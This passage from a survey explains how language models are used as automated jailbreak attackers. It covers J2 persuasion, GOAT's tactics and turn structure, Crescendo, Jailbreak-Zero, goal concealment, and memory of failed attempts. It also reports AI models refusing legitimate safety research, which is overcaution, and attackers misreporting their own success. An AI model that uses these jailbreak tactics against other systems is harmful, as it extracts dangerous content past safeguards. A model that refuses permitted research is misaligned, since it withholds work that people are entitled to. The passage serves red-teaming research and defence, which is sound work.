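Neither kind of unlocking works on a closed model unless its developer lets customers change the weights, but a tester can still change the text in the model's context. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* whether a person could talk a refusal-trained model into becoming an attacker, which they call a J2 attacker. One of the researchers, an experienced red teamer, held a long conversation with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and argued that jailbreaking other models would help safety more than it would cause harm. The red teamer wanted the model to help knowingly, without a cover story to keep up for the rest of the attack.

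The researchers then put the same conversation, unedited, in front of 12 other model versions. They checked whether each one agreed and whether it could write some jailbreaks for use against GPT-4o. Ten of them became attackers:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic
- GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro from Google

The other two failed for different reasons. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused extremely often. It sometimes agreed after a further message from the researchers, but it often went back to refusing within a few turns. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning showed that it misinterpreted the prompt as a request to carry out the harmful goal itself, and it refused for that reason. Kritz and colleagues suspected that R1 might just need different prompts. The later study by Hagendorff and colleagues supports this,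 since R1 was one of their most successful attackers when given a system prompt written for the purpose.

Even among the ten successful models, an attacker sometimes agreed to help and then refused to continue. Kritz and colleagues say that such an attacker "regrets" its decision. This happened most often while the attacker was planning its first attempt, and most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prepared reply usually got the attack moving again. OpenAI's o3 also went back on its agreement, but usually after the target had answered and the attack was over. Hagendorff and colleagues found that R1 also often withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that it had succeeded. A late refusal matters little if the tester needs only one harmful reply, but it ends the conversation too early if the tester wants to know how much further the target would go.

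Persuasion does not change the model's weights, so the attacker keeps all of its ability, and the tester can use models stronger than any open one. It requires a skilled person but no special hardware. Persuading GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro took fairly short conversations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku took much longer. Other testers cannot reuse the persuading prompts because Scale AI, which ran the study, kept them private to prevent misuse. A provider can also replace the model at any time, and the same conversation may then stop working.

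The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and some later ones seem harder to recruit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on AI research tasks. They refused far more often when the task had a safety-related purpose than when it had a general one. GPT-5 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less. The tasks did not involve writing jailbreaks, so they do not directly test the J2 approach. Still, appealing to safety benefits may make some newer models more likely to refuse.

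### When a model attacks a copy of itself

A J2 attacker can also attack the model it came from. Kritz and colleagues tried this with 50 HarmBench behaviours, mostly involving weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and crime. The attacker had up to ten rounds per behaviour and chose its own strategy. They report that the success rate of these self-attacks rose with model release date over 12 months, by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models.

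This does not necessarily mean that the safeguards got worse. The same model plays both sides, so a low success rate can reflect either a robust target or an incompetent attacker, and a rising one may be due to better attackers. Either way, a user who cannot get a dangerous answer directly can persuade the model to become an attacker and use it against a fresh copy of itself. The user only has to persuade the model to help with jailbreaking, and the attacker then works on each harmful topic in turn. Kritz and colleagues call this a detour around safeguards that developers built against direct jailbreaks. Developers therefore need to test whether a model will attack other models as well as whether it will answer harmful questions.

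### Willing to attack but not to answer

A model that refuses to give harmful content can still help extract it from another model. Refusal training consists largely of requests for harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon. An attacker's messages seldom contain anything harmful, so a model can learn to refuse requests for harmful content without learning to refuse to act as an attacker.

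Halloran's experiments show that a large drop in a model's direct refusals can bring only a small gain in its success as an attacker. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.4% of direct harmful requests, yet as an attacker it succeeded on 61.5% of the goals against a copy of itself. Removing the refusal direction cut its direct refusals to 9.9% but raised its success as an attacker only to 64.9%. Llama 3.1 8B also scored the replies, so the absolute figures may be too high, though the same scorer judged both versions. A reasoning version of Qwen3 4B showed the opposite pattern. The edit cut its direct refusals only from 81.2% to 70.6%, but its success rate against the ordinary Qwen3 4B rose from 75.0% to 88.5%.

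Conversely, some of the models that Panfilov and colleagues unlocked were willing to provide harmful content but did not attack, because they answered the request themselves. A model may also refuse to help with testing even when nobody asks it for anything harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to assist staff at the AI Security Institute with their own research. The staff reproduced one of these refusals with the Opus 4.5 preview, which objected to research that involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.

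Asking a candidate attacker a list of harmful questions is therefore a poor way for a tester to find out whether it will do the job. Trying it in the actual role, with some of the actual goals, is better. Developers face a harder choice, because training a model to refuse all help with jailbreaking would close this route to harmful content but would also block outside researchers who want to test safeguards and have no helpful-only model of their own.

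## How instructions in the system prompt make a general model an attacker

To be a useful attacker, a model needs to know how to attack as well as be willing to. If it is told only to get a secret out of another model, it may ask for the secret, receive a refusal and ask again. Testers therefore explain how to attack in red-team instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Instructions written for models usually open with a role and a goal, and often add that no ethical constraints apply. They range from one sentence, for an attacker with attack-specific training, to more than 500 words.

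GOAT is a good system to study in detail because Pavlova and colleagues published most of its prompt templates and because its helpful-only attacker had no attack-specific training.

### What GOAT's instructions contain

The system prompt first describes the attacker's situation. On each turn, the attacker receives its own last message and the target's reply, and it must write a new message that brings the target closer to the goal. If there is no reply yet, it must open the conversation. The prompt casts the attacker as a red-teaming assistant with a set of techniques, and places the goal, such as one of the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, between markers.

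Next come the tactics. Each has a name, a definition and some example conversations. The researchers published short definitions but kept the exact wording and the examples private to limit misuse. In the 2024 experiment, the attacker had seven tactics:

| Tactic | What the attacker asks the target to do |
|---|---|
| Response priming | Begin the reply with a phrase that implies agreement |
| Refusal suppression | Avoid the usual wording of a refusal |
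| Dual response | Write two answers, one cautious and one not |
| Opposite intent | Reverse a refusal or a harmless answer |
| Topic splitting | Deal with the request in the middle of several harmless ones |
| Hypothetical | Answer within a story or an imagined situation |
| Persona modification | Answer as a different person or character |

Response priming and refusal suppression exploit the fact that a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. A reply that begins by agreeing therefore tends to continue that way. Dual response, opposite intent and topic splitting put something acceptable next to the harmful request, so the whole message looks more like one the target should answer. Hypotheticals and personas change the apparent purpose of the request. The attacker can use one tactic or combine several in a message.

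The system prompt also fixes the form of the attacker's output, which must have four parts:

1. an observation about the target's last reply
2. a thought about what that reply means for the goal
3. a strategy for the next message, usually naming a tactic
4. the message itself

This is a variant of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Pavlova and colleagues deliberately had the model write the message last, so its analysis of the previous reply is already in the context and can influence the wording. An analysis written after the message could only justify it.

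The attacker gets its remaining instructions from two shorter templates. The first is an instruction to start the conversation. The program fills in the second after every reply with the goal, the attacker's last message and the target's answer. The second also includes an instruction not to state the goal again, except indirectly.

Later attackers similarly divide their instructions into fixed and changing text. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), a paper about prompt injection, describes an attacker that receives a role prompt once and a second prompt that the program rewrites for every attempt. Under the role prompt, the attacker must analyze why its last attempt failed and then write a new injection. The paper gives efficiency as one reason for the split, because the system can store the processed role prompt and reuse it. Even GPT-Red, which had extensive training in attacks, receives its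 goal and the limits on what it may change as instructions, so that Wallace and colleagues can use it on new systems.

### A conversation about a PIN

GOAT's program keeps two histories of the same conversation. The attacker's history, C_A, starts with the system prompt and the opening instruction. The target's history, C_T, starts empty. Each turn then has four steps:

1. The attacker reads C_A and writes its four-part output.
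2. The program adds the whole output to C_A but only the message to C_T.
3. The target reads C_T and replies, and the program adds the reply to C_T.
4. The program puts the goal, the message and the reply into the follow-up template and adds the result to C_A.

As a harmless example, suppose a tester gives the target a system prompt with a made-up PIN, 4926, and an instruction to keep it secret. The attacker's goal is to make the target reveal the PIN. The attacker is told that the target has a PIN but not what it is.

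On the first turn, the attacker observes that the conversation has not started, reasons that a direct question would probably fail, and picks the hypothetical tactic. It asks the target for a short scene in which a forgetful office manager reads the PIN from a note. The target receives this request but not the attacker's reasoning. It writes the scene but leaves out the number, and explains that it can't share the PIN.

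The attacker now observes that the target wrote the scene and refused only the number. It reasons that a smaller request might succeed and chooses topic splitting as its strategy. In its second message, it requests a title for the scene, a proverb about memory and the sum of the digits on the note. The target supplies all three, giving the sum as 21.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, but only 592 have digits that add up to 21. So the attacker has made progress, although a judge that checks only whether the target revealed the PIN would still record a failure. C_T now contains two messages and two replies. C_A contains the system prompt, the opening instruction, two four-part outputs and two follow-up instructions.

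Suppose the target finishes the scene on the third turn and has the manager read out 1234. A careful attacker would recognize that the target must have invented the number, because its digits add up to 10, but a careless one might treat the reply as a success. That mistake might waste the attacker's remaining turns, but it wouldn't affect the measured result, because in GOAT a separate judge scores the replies after the conversation, and a judge given the PIN would reject 1234.

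The published conversations follow the same pattern with harmful goals. In one, the attacker tried to get GPT-3.5 Turbo to write extremist propaganda. It began with a persona and topic splitting, then moved to a hypothetical, a dual response and opposite intent. When the target reversed its previous answer but condemned what it had written, the attacker noted this and used refusal suppression to remove the condemnation. A fixed script could not have included that last step, because it depended on what the target had just written.

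### Adding a tactic

A tester can add an eighth tactic by writing its name, a definition and, if possible, an example conversation into the system prompt. This changes the attacker's messages straight away without changing its weights. Everything in a model's context affects the probabilities of the tokens it writes next, and a helpful-only model has learned to carry out the tasks described to it. Pavlova and colleagues chose this design to avoid fine-tuning the attacker for each new tactic.

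The open test tool garak includes its own version of GOAT, which requires little from the tester. A custom tactic needs only a name and a definition. The tester can also replace the attacker's system prompt, the two shorter templates, and the attacker model, which is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by default. Unlike Meta's version, garak's has a judge that checks the target's replies during the conversation and ends it as soon as one counts as a jailbreak.

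A system prompt can only draw on abilities that the attacker already has, so defining a tactic based on an obscure language will not help a model that can't write the language. Pavlova and colleagues also warn that instructions can be hard to follow when the context contains a long system prompt, a long reply from the target and other material. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* receives only the stored strategies that best match the current case, together with templates and examples. It may use one strategy as it is, combine several or develop its own. This probably manages a large collection better than putting every tactic in every prompt.

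It is unclear how much each of GOAT's tactics contributes to its success. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker usually opened with a hypothetical and often used a persona, while its last-turn tactics were more evenly spread. But these counts include only successes, and the attacker may have opened with hypotheticals just as often when it failed. If so, the counts reflect the attacker's habits more than the effectiveness of its tactics.

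### GOAT and Crescendo with the same attacker

In the 2024 experiment on JailbreakBench, GOAT attacked five models: three small Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Its ASR@10 was lowest against Llama 2 7B, at 85%, against 88% for GPT-4 Turbo and 97% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 2 7B, the oldest of the Llama models, could process only 4,096 tokens of context, so the researchers limited conversations to five turns. When a target ran out of context before the fifth turn, the conversation counted as a success only if an earlier reply had broken the rules. Some of Llama 2 7B's apparent resistance may therefore be due to shorter conversations.

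Pavlova and colleagues at Meta compared GOAT with Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless question, often about history or education, and escalates gradually. They rebuilt Crescendo with its original prompts and retry rules but replaced its original attacker, GPT-4, with their helpful-only model. They limited both methods to five requests to the target. GOAT had the higher ASR@1 and ASR@10 on every target. It also needed a third as many model calls per turn, because its attacker assesses the replies itself, while Crescendo uses a separate judge during the conversation.

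Both methods used the same attacker model, so a more willing or more capable attacker can't explain GOAT's lead. We can't tell from this comparison which of GOAT's instructions were responsible, because its tactics, its four-part output and its way of assessing replies all differ from Crescendo's. The limit of five requests probably also helped GOAT, because Crescendo, which escalates slowly, took more turns to reach its best results.

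*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later compared Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks, not including GOAT, under the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. Changing these limits, or the judge, substantially changed the ranking. The safest conclusion is therefore that GOAT is the stronger method when the attacker has only a few turns.

The 2025 ICML version of the GOAT paper reports an ASR@10 of 96% for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 94% for GPT-4o. The gap between the two Llama models is five of 100 goals. Pavlova and colleagues thus showed that the method also works on larger targets, but their figures compare targets, not attackers. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier.

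Nobody outside Meta can repeat the original experiment exactly. *SEMA* (2026) notes that the 2024 GOAT paper does not name the attacker model or include code, and its own tests use GPT-4o mini as the attacker for both GOAT and Crescendo. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026) also uses both methods as baselines, with two Mistral models from early 2024 as attackers. A success rate for "GOAT" in a later paper can therefore come from the same instructions given to a much weaker or less willing model.

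### Hiding the goal from the target

GOAT's follow-up template forbids the attacker from stating its goal openly. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IBM that gives some idea of how much this rule helps. The attacker's instructions were much simpler than GOAT's and consisted of the harmful question, a request to provoke an unsafe answer and three suggestions. The attacker could claim a good reason for asking, be extremely polite and offer rewards, or say it needed the information for a film or book. The models were all from 2023, and each attacked a copy of itself on 100 harmful questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

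The table shows the average of the highest score in each conversation. Apart from the single question in the top row, all conversations had five turns.

| Conversation | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral 8x7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question asked once | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| Question first, then a fixed complaint about each answer | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
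| Question first, then the attacker steers | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 1.52 |
| Attacker steers from the start | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.59 | 2.64 | 1.74 |

The average rose from 1.23 to 1.52 when a model wrote the later messages in place of a repeated complaint, and to 1.74 when it also wrote the opening message and so could conceal its goal. When the attacker could choose its opening, the first reply was often already the most harmful in the conversation, which suggests that its cover story worked immediately. An attacker that had to open with the harmful question rarely succeeded on the first turn and had to recover from a refusal.

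Concealment slightly lowered the score for Llama 2 13B, however, and steering after an open start didn't change the score for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores are also low. An average of 1.74 on this scale means that most conversations produced little or nothing harmful. Part of concealment's advantage may come from an extra message, since an attacker that conceals its goal writes five messages and one that has to start with the harmful question writes only four. Kour and colleagues didn't report a significance test for this comparison, but they did for a stronger version of concealment, in which the attacker drafts five messages on every turn and keeps the one that draws the most harmful reply. That version did significantly better than the open start for the three models on which they reported the test.

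An attacker needs some understanding of the target's rules to know what to conceal. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes attacks on agents that must follow a company's policy, such as an airline's. The attacking system, CRAFT, consists of several prompted agents, one of which advises on what to avoid mentioning. Using GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the researchers measured how the success rate changed when they removed parts of the system. Reasoning about the policy was critical. The advice on what to avoid was also important, because an attack usually stalled once the target had recognised the intent or firmly refused.

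### The attacker's own strategy or a person's

GOAT's attacker chooses from tactics that people discovered. A capable model may be able to invent its own, and Kritz and colleagues tested this with their J2 attackers, the refusal-trained models they had persuaded to help. For each of 200 HarmBench behaviours, the attacker first had up to ten rounds with a strategy of its own choice. If all ten failed, the program cleared them from the attacker's context and gave it another ten rounds with a strategy written by experienced red teamers. There were eight of these strategies, used in a fixed order, and the process stopped at the first success.

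Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful attacker against GPT-4o, with an attack success rate of 97.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target, and the best attacker against it, o3, reached 60.5%. The human strategies raised every attacker's success rate, and more so against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o. Reasoning models needed these strategies less. Models without reasoning training were worse at finding strategies but good at executing them, so they also became strong attackers when given the human strategies.

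The size of this benefit is hard to judge. An attacker that used all eight human strategies had up to 80 additional rounds, and it would probably have achieved a few of the remaining goals in that many rounds with its own strategies. To separate the effect of the human strategies from that of the extra rounds, the researchers would have needed to give other attackers the same number of rounds without the human strategies. The test also doesn't show how well the human strategies would have worked on the goals that the attacker achieved by itself.

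Some attacks ask a model to invent many different strategies for each goal. Zhang and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling messages from one fixed strategy could work about as well, if the system was good at writing messages and at deciding when to retry or start over. When they swapped parts between attacks one at a time, the part that writes the next message explained most of the variation in success. Rewriting failed messages and deciding when to restart made a moderate difference. They combined the best parts of Crescendo and another attack, X-Teaming, into an attack that beat both of them on 19 of 21 targets.

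A tester with limited time should therefore probably spend more of it on improving how the attacker turns a strategy into messages than on lengthening the list of strategies. Human strategies seem most worth the effort when the target is robust and the attacker is not a reasoning model.

### An attacker without tactics

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) designed *Jailbreak-Zero*, another system from Meta, to rely as little as possible on human expertise, and its prompt includes no tactics. In the prompt, they assign the model the role of red-teaming assistant, tell it that ethical and legal considerations do not apply, describe one harmful behaviour and warn that the target has safeguards. The attacker has to reason about ways around these safeguards, summarise its strategy and then write a single message, without ever seeing a reply.

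The system makes up for the sparse instructions by generating many messages. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, wrote 1,000 messages for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. The system tried these on two smaller models standing in for the target, then sent the target the 30 that worked best for each behaviour. A behaviour counted as a success if any of the 30 worked. The ASR was 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

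The researchers also tried the prompt from PAIR, an older method whose instructions include human-written strategies. They changed only the prompt, although in PAIR the attacker repeatedly rewrites one message in response to the target's replies.

| Attacker | Prompt | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Jailbreak-Zero | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PAIR | 99.5% | 96.5% |
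| Vicuna 13B | Jailbreak-Zero | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 80.5% | 33.0% |

Changing the prompt moved the result by at most 2.5 points, while changing the attacker model moved it by up to 65.5. Hu and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters little, but their selection process may hide its effect. If a better prompt doubled the share of messages that work, picking the best 30 out of 1,000 would still give nearly the same result, because either prompt would usually produce 30 good messages.

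A Google study of an attacker without this kind of selection found a larger effect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs and texts by trial and selection, to rewrite their attacker's prompts. The success rate of a single message rose from 20% to 26%. The researchers did not publish the improved prompts.

With the same attacker and the same number of tokens, Jailbreak-Zero did better than two methods that depend on human strategies. Its success rate was 98.0% against GPT-4o and 92.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 86.5% and 37.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo and lower rates for PAIR. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strategies, because both of those methods refine their messages step by step, but it does show that a capable model can attack successfully without human strategies.

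Newer targets gave more varied results. The ASR was 95.5% for gpt-oss-20b and 87.5% for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's two open models, and 56.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5's ASR was 14.0% with minimal reasoning and 23.0% with low reasoning. It was zero with medium reasoning, but most of those requests returned an error instead of an answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked them, in which case the zero doesn't measure the model's own refusals.

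### Goals and policies

In a second version of the Jailbreak-Zero prompt, a policy replaces the specific behaviour. The attacker receives the name of a category, such as violent crimes, and a definition of what counts as a violation, then has to come up with a behaviour itself. Hu and colleagues used the 14 categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Testers can update such a prompt by editing a definition, and the attacker can find problems that nobody thought to list. Its results are also unaffected if the target has memorised refusals to a public benchmark.

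The success rate here is the share of the attacker's messages that work, not the share of goals, and a message counted only if all five of the target's sampled replies to it were unsafe. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 21.1% of messages succeeded, and the rate was above 10% in 9 of the 14 categories. Since the attacker chooses what to ask for, it can drift towards the mildest violations of a policy, so a high rate does not mean the target would help with the worst ones.

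The attacker can also keep returning to the same subject. A third version of the prompt includes a message that has already worked and requires the attacker to find a different topic. This increased the average number of distinct topics per category from 196 to 225, but it lowered the success rate to 16.3% and the number of categories above 10% from nine to eight. A tester may accept that loss when collecting training data for a safer model, but may not when checking whether a category has any weakness at all.

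### Testing the wording directly

Feffer and colleagues ran the most direct test of instructions in November 2026. They took five sets of instructions from real human red-teaming exercises and had a model revise each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, used each version to write 100 messages for each of five open targets. The PAIR procedure then refined these 22,500 messages.

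Describing the harm more specifically didn't reliably raise the ASR, which was 18.3% when the instructions named only a broad area, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they also named a particular harm. The effect varied by topic and target. With GLM-5.2, the largest target, instructions about physical harm in general had an ASR of 13.9%, but those that named a specific poison had an ASR of only 5.3%, apparently because the topic triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest ASR across all targets, at 22.7%.

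Instructions that included examples had an ASR of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower ASR (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may make it more likely to refuse. Instructions of medium length did worse than short or long ones. These findings are weaker than they look, because the researchers didn't vary examples, definitions or length independently. Whether a version had examples or a definition depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts differ in many other ways.

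The researchers also compared the influence of the instructions with that of the target. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Starting from an attack success rate of 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Both effects are modest and similar in size. The five targets were all open models from two developers. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker.

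The numbers probably understate how much instructions can matter. Feffer and colleagues varied only the text used to produce the first draft of each message, and kept PAIR's own instructions for refining the drafts the same. The drafts had been unsuccessful without refinement, so much of the attacking skill came from the refinement, whose instructions the experiment did not vary.

### When the attacker answers its instructions

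Red-team instructions can fail even if the attacker is willing. Pavlova and colleagues report that an attacker sometimes responds to the attack strategy instead of carrying it out. In the PIN example, such an attacker might read the definition of the hypothetical tactic and itself write the scene with the office manager, including an invented PIN. The target would then receive a finished story with no request in it, and might only comment on the story. The unlocked models in the previous section made a similar mistake when they carried out the harmful goal themselves.

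A model can easily make this mistake because nearly all of its training conversations contain one user with one request, and the natural response is to fulfil it. GOAT's context instead contains a harmful request for the attacker to pass on in disguise, descriptions of tactics to use on another model, and that model's replies to analyse. Pavlova and colleagues therefore say that the attacker needs to be good at reasoning as well as willing.

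The attacker's reasoning can also leak to the target. GOAT's program removes the attacker's observation, thought and strategy and passes on only the message, which works only if the attacker labels all four parts correctly. In J2, the attacker plans in a separate stage. When the attack begins, the program sends the attacker a prompt stating that the target will see everything the attacker writes, and that it must leave out its plans and inner thoughts.

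Asking for reasoning can also lead an attacker with some refusal training to refuse. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning mode when it wrote attacks, because the model refused with it on. While planning, J2 attackers also sometimes went back on their agreement to help. A helpful-only model should be less likely to refuse, so it can probably make better use of GOAT's four-part format than a model that has only agreed to help.

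Attackers also misjudge their own results. In early trials of J2, the attacker judged its own attempts and claimed success far too often. Kritz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the attempts instead, and had o3 recheck the successes with a prompt the attacker never saw. The documentation for garak advises using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a model that fills several of these roles may miss successful attacks.

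## How an attacker learns from failed attempts without training

A prompted attacker's weights don't change during a test, but it can still improve because the program adds its past messages, the target's replies and any feedback to its context. Researchers call this in-context learning. The attacker loses the improvement if the program clears its context.

### Independent and sequential attempts

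A tester limited to ten queries to the target can have the attacker write each message from its instructions alone, so that the ten messages differ only by chance. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling. Alternatively, the attacker can read the target's reply to each message before it writes the next.

The earlier formula for independent attempts assumes the same chance of success every time. In a sequence, the chance can change along the way. If attempt i succeeds with probability p_i after the earlier ones have failed, then

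P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_k).

Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success in both cases, and the sequential attacker learns enough from each failure to raise its next chance by two percentage points.

| Attempts | Independent | Sequential | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| 5 | 23% | 38% | 15 |
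| 10 | 40% | 78% | 38 |

The difference in success rate between a sequence of attempts and independent attempts starts at zero, because the first attempt has no earlier failures to learn from. It grows as the attacker learns from more failures, but must eventually shrink because neither rate can exceed 100%. A sequence can also do worse than independent attempts if the attacker draws the wrong lesson from a refusal.

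In the PIN example from the previous section, the target revealed the sum of the digits, which left 592 of the 10,000 possible PINs. An attacker that starts afresh loses this clue. If an attacker could get a truthful answer to one yes-or-no question per query, it could find any four-digit PIN in 14 queries, because 14 answers can distinguish 2^14, or 16,384, possibilities. Fourteen independent guesses would have a 0.14% chance of finding it. Wallace and colleagues show that their trained attacker, GPT-Red, found the PIN 3207 with a search of this kind, in which each reply rules out a group of the remaining possibilities.

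### OpenAI's comparison

The same paper, from July 2026, compares the two approaches by prompting the internal helpful-only model mentioned earlier to attack a GPT-5-series model. In each task, a high-priority message, such as the target's system prompt, contains an instruction, and the attacker fills an empty slot in a lower-priority message, such as the user's. The attack succeeds if the target breaks the instruction. A program can check the outcome of many of these tasks, so the results probably depend less on a judge's opinion than those of most jailbreak tests.

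In the baseline, the attacker made N independent attempts, while in the other version it had a tool for querying the target N times in sequence. The attacker writes its attack to a file and gives the tool the file's path. The tool puts the attack in the slot, runs the target and returns information such as a record of the target's behaviour, its token probabilities and comments from judge models. The attacker can then edit one part of the file and leave the rest unchanged, or write code that produces many variants from a template.

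Both success rates rose with the number of queries. For the same number of queries, the attacker with the tool succeeded on more tasks, and its lead grew as it made more calls. The paper shows this in a graph and doesn't state the rates in the text.

If the attacker learns from its failures, its lead over independent attempts should grow. Independent attempts soon succeed on the tasks where the attacker's usual approach works. The remaining tasks need a message it rarely writes, so further independent attempts add few successes. A record of the last failure can help the attacker find such a message. For instance, if a target refuses because it recognises an attempt to override its system prompt, an attacker with that record can stop mentioning the system prompt, while one without it would probably mention it again.

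The experiment doesn't show how much of the lead came from memory alone, because the tool also supplied token probabilities and judges' comments. An attacker that saw only the target's replies might have gained less.

Wallace and colleagues found a similar benefit for GPT-5.5, which they prompted to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red teamers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and significantly better when it could use the tool to query the target.

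### What the target remembers

A sequential attacker always has access to its earlier attempts, but the target may not. In PAIR, the method from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the attacker uses the whole history, while the target answers each message without any history. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker gets the history because a strong attacker should adapt to what has happened so far. In GOAT, both models have access to the conversation history.

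GOAT's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4 Turbo rose considerably when Pavlova and colleagues allowed several turns instead of one. They suggest that extra turns let the attacker continue a strategy or change it, but also that the target's safety may vary with conversation length. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Some increase was also inevitable, because a longer conversation contains more replies that could count as a success.

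Kour and colleagues tested a simplified version of PAIR, in which the target has no memory. The attacker sent the harmful question unchanged and then had four more tries. Before each, it saw its earlier messages and the target's answers, but no score from a judge. On their scale from 1 to 5, the best of the five answers averaged 1.84, compared with 1.07 for asking the question once. An attacker that hid its goal from the start and steered a five-turn conversation averaged slightly less, 1.74, with the same number of queries.

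Five tries should beat one even without learning, so the first comparison is weak evidence about memory. The stronger version of concealment came closest to independent sampling, because the attacker wrote its five drafts per turn without seeing how the target had answered the others. That version averaged 2.07 but needed 25 queries. Llama 2 13B was an exception, where the attacker that saw its earlier failures scored higher (1.60 against 1.46). The study therefore shows that models from 2023 could make some use of earlier answers, but not whether this works better than an equal number of fresh attempts.

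### Remembering failures that the target forgets

*Reject, Remember, Retry* describes a more direct test. Programs that call a model through a developer interface often resend the whole conversation with each request, so they can leave parts out. In this system, a judge scores every reply from 0 to 100. If the score doesn't beat the best one so far, the program usually deletes the exchange from the target's conversation, so the target's next input doesn't include its earlier refusal. Another model keeps a short summary for the attacker, covering what the attacker tried, why it failed and which ideas remain open.

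The researchers then changed parts of the system while keeping the number of queries per run the same. They averaged the results over two older targets, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, each tested on a different set of tasks.

| What the attacker sees | Failed exchanges deleted for the target? | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, including failures | Yes | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Conversation, plus the judge's explanation of each failure | Yes | 48.3% | 6,277 |
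| Conversation without the failures | Yes | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Summary, including failures | No | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The third attacker can retry as often as the first but doesn't know what it has already tried, so its retries resemble independent attempts. Remembering the failures adds about 15 points here. The last row suggests that this memory helps much less when the target can still see its own refusals. It seems to matter little whether the attacker gets a summary or the judge's explanations. The published rates for one of the task sets are all multiples of one fifteenth, so that set probably has 15 tasks. If so, a single task would move the average by more than the gap between the first two rows.

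Yang, Lee and colleagues argued in 2025 that multi-turn jailbreaks may succeed largely through repeated sampling. The ablation is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, and so is a comparison with GOAT, Crescendo and ActorAttack. On HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, the new system had an ASR@1 of 24.4% with at most 20 queries, while the best of the three older methods had an ASR@5 of 15.6% with up to 100. But the researchers left to future work a comparison with the same number of independent single messages.

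Memory can also help against newer targets. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) tested an attacker that selects entries from a stored memory of past attacks and varies them. The table compares this attacker with the strongest rival method on each target.

| Target | Within 10 attempts: memory / rival | Within 20 attempts: memory / rival |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 46.67% / 23.33% | 94.67% / 64.00% |
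| MiniMax | 75.33% / 32.67% | 96.67% / 70.67% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.33% / 26.00% | 90.00% / 62.00% |

On Kimi and Qwen3.5, the lead of the attacker with memory grew between the tenth and twentieth attempts, as in the OpenAI experiment. On MiniMax it shrank, because that attacker was already close to 100%. The comparison was with different methods, so memory may not explain the whole lead.

### J2's cycles of planning, attack and review

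The J2 attackers of Kritz and colleagues learn between conversations instead of during a single one. Each cycle has three stages:

1. The attacker receives the harmful goal and a strategy, and plans its approach.
2. It holds a conversation of a fixed number of turns with the target.
3. GPT-4o judges the conversation and writes a report. The attacker reads the report, rates its own attempt out of 5 and says whether and how it could improve.

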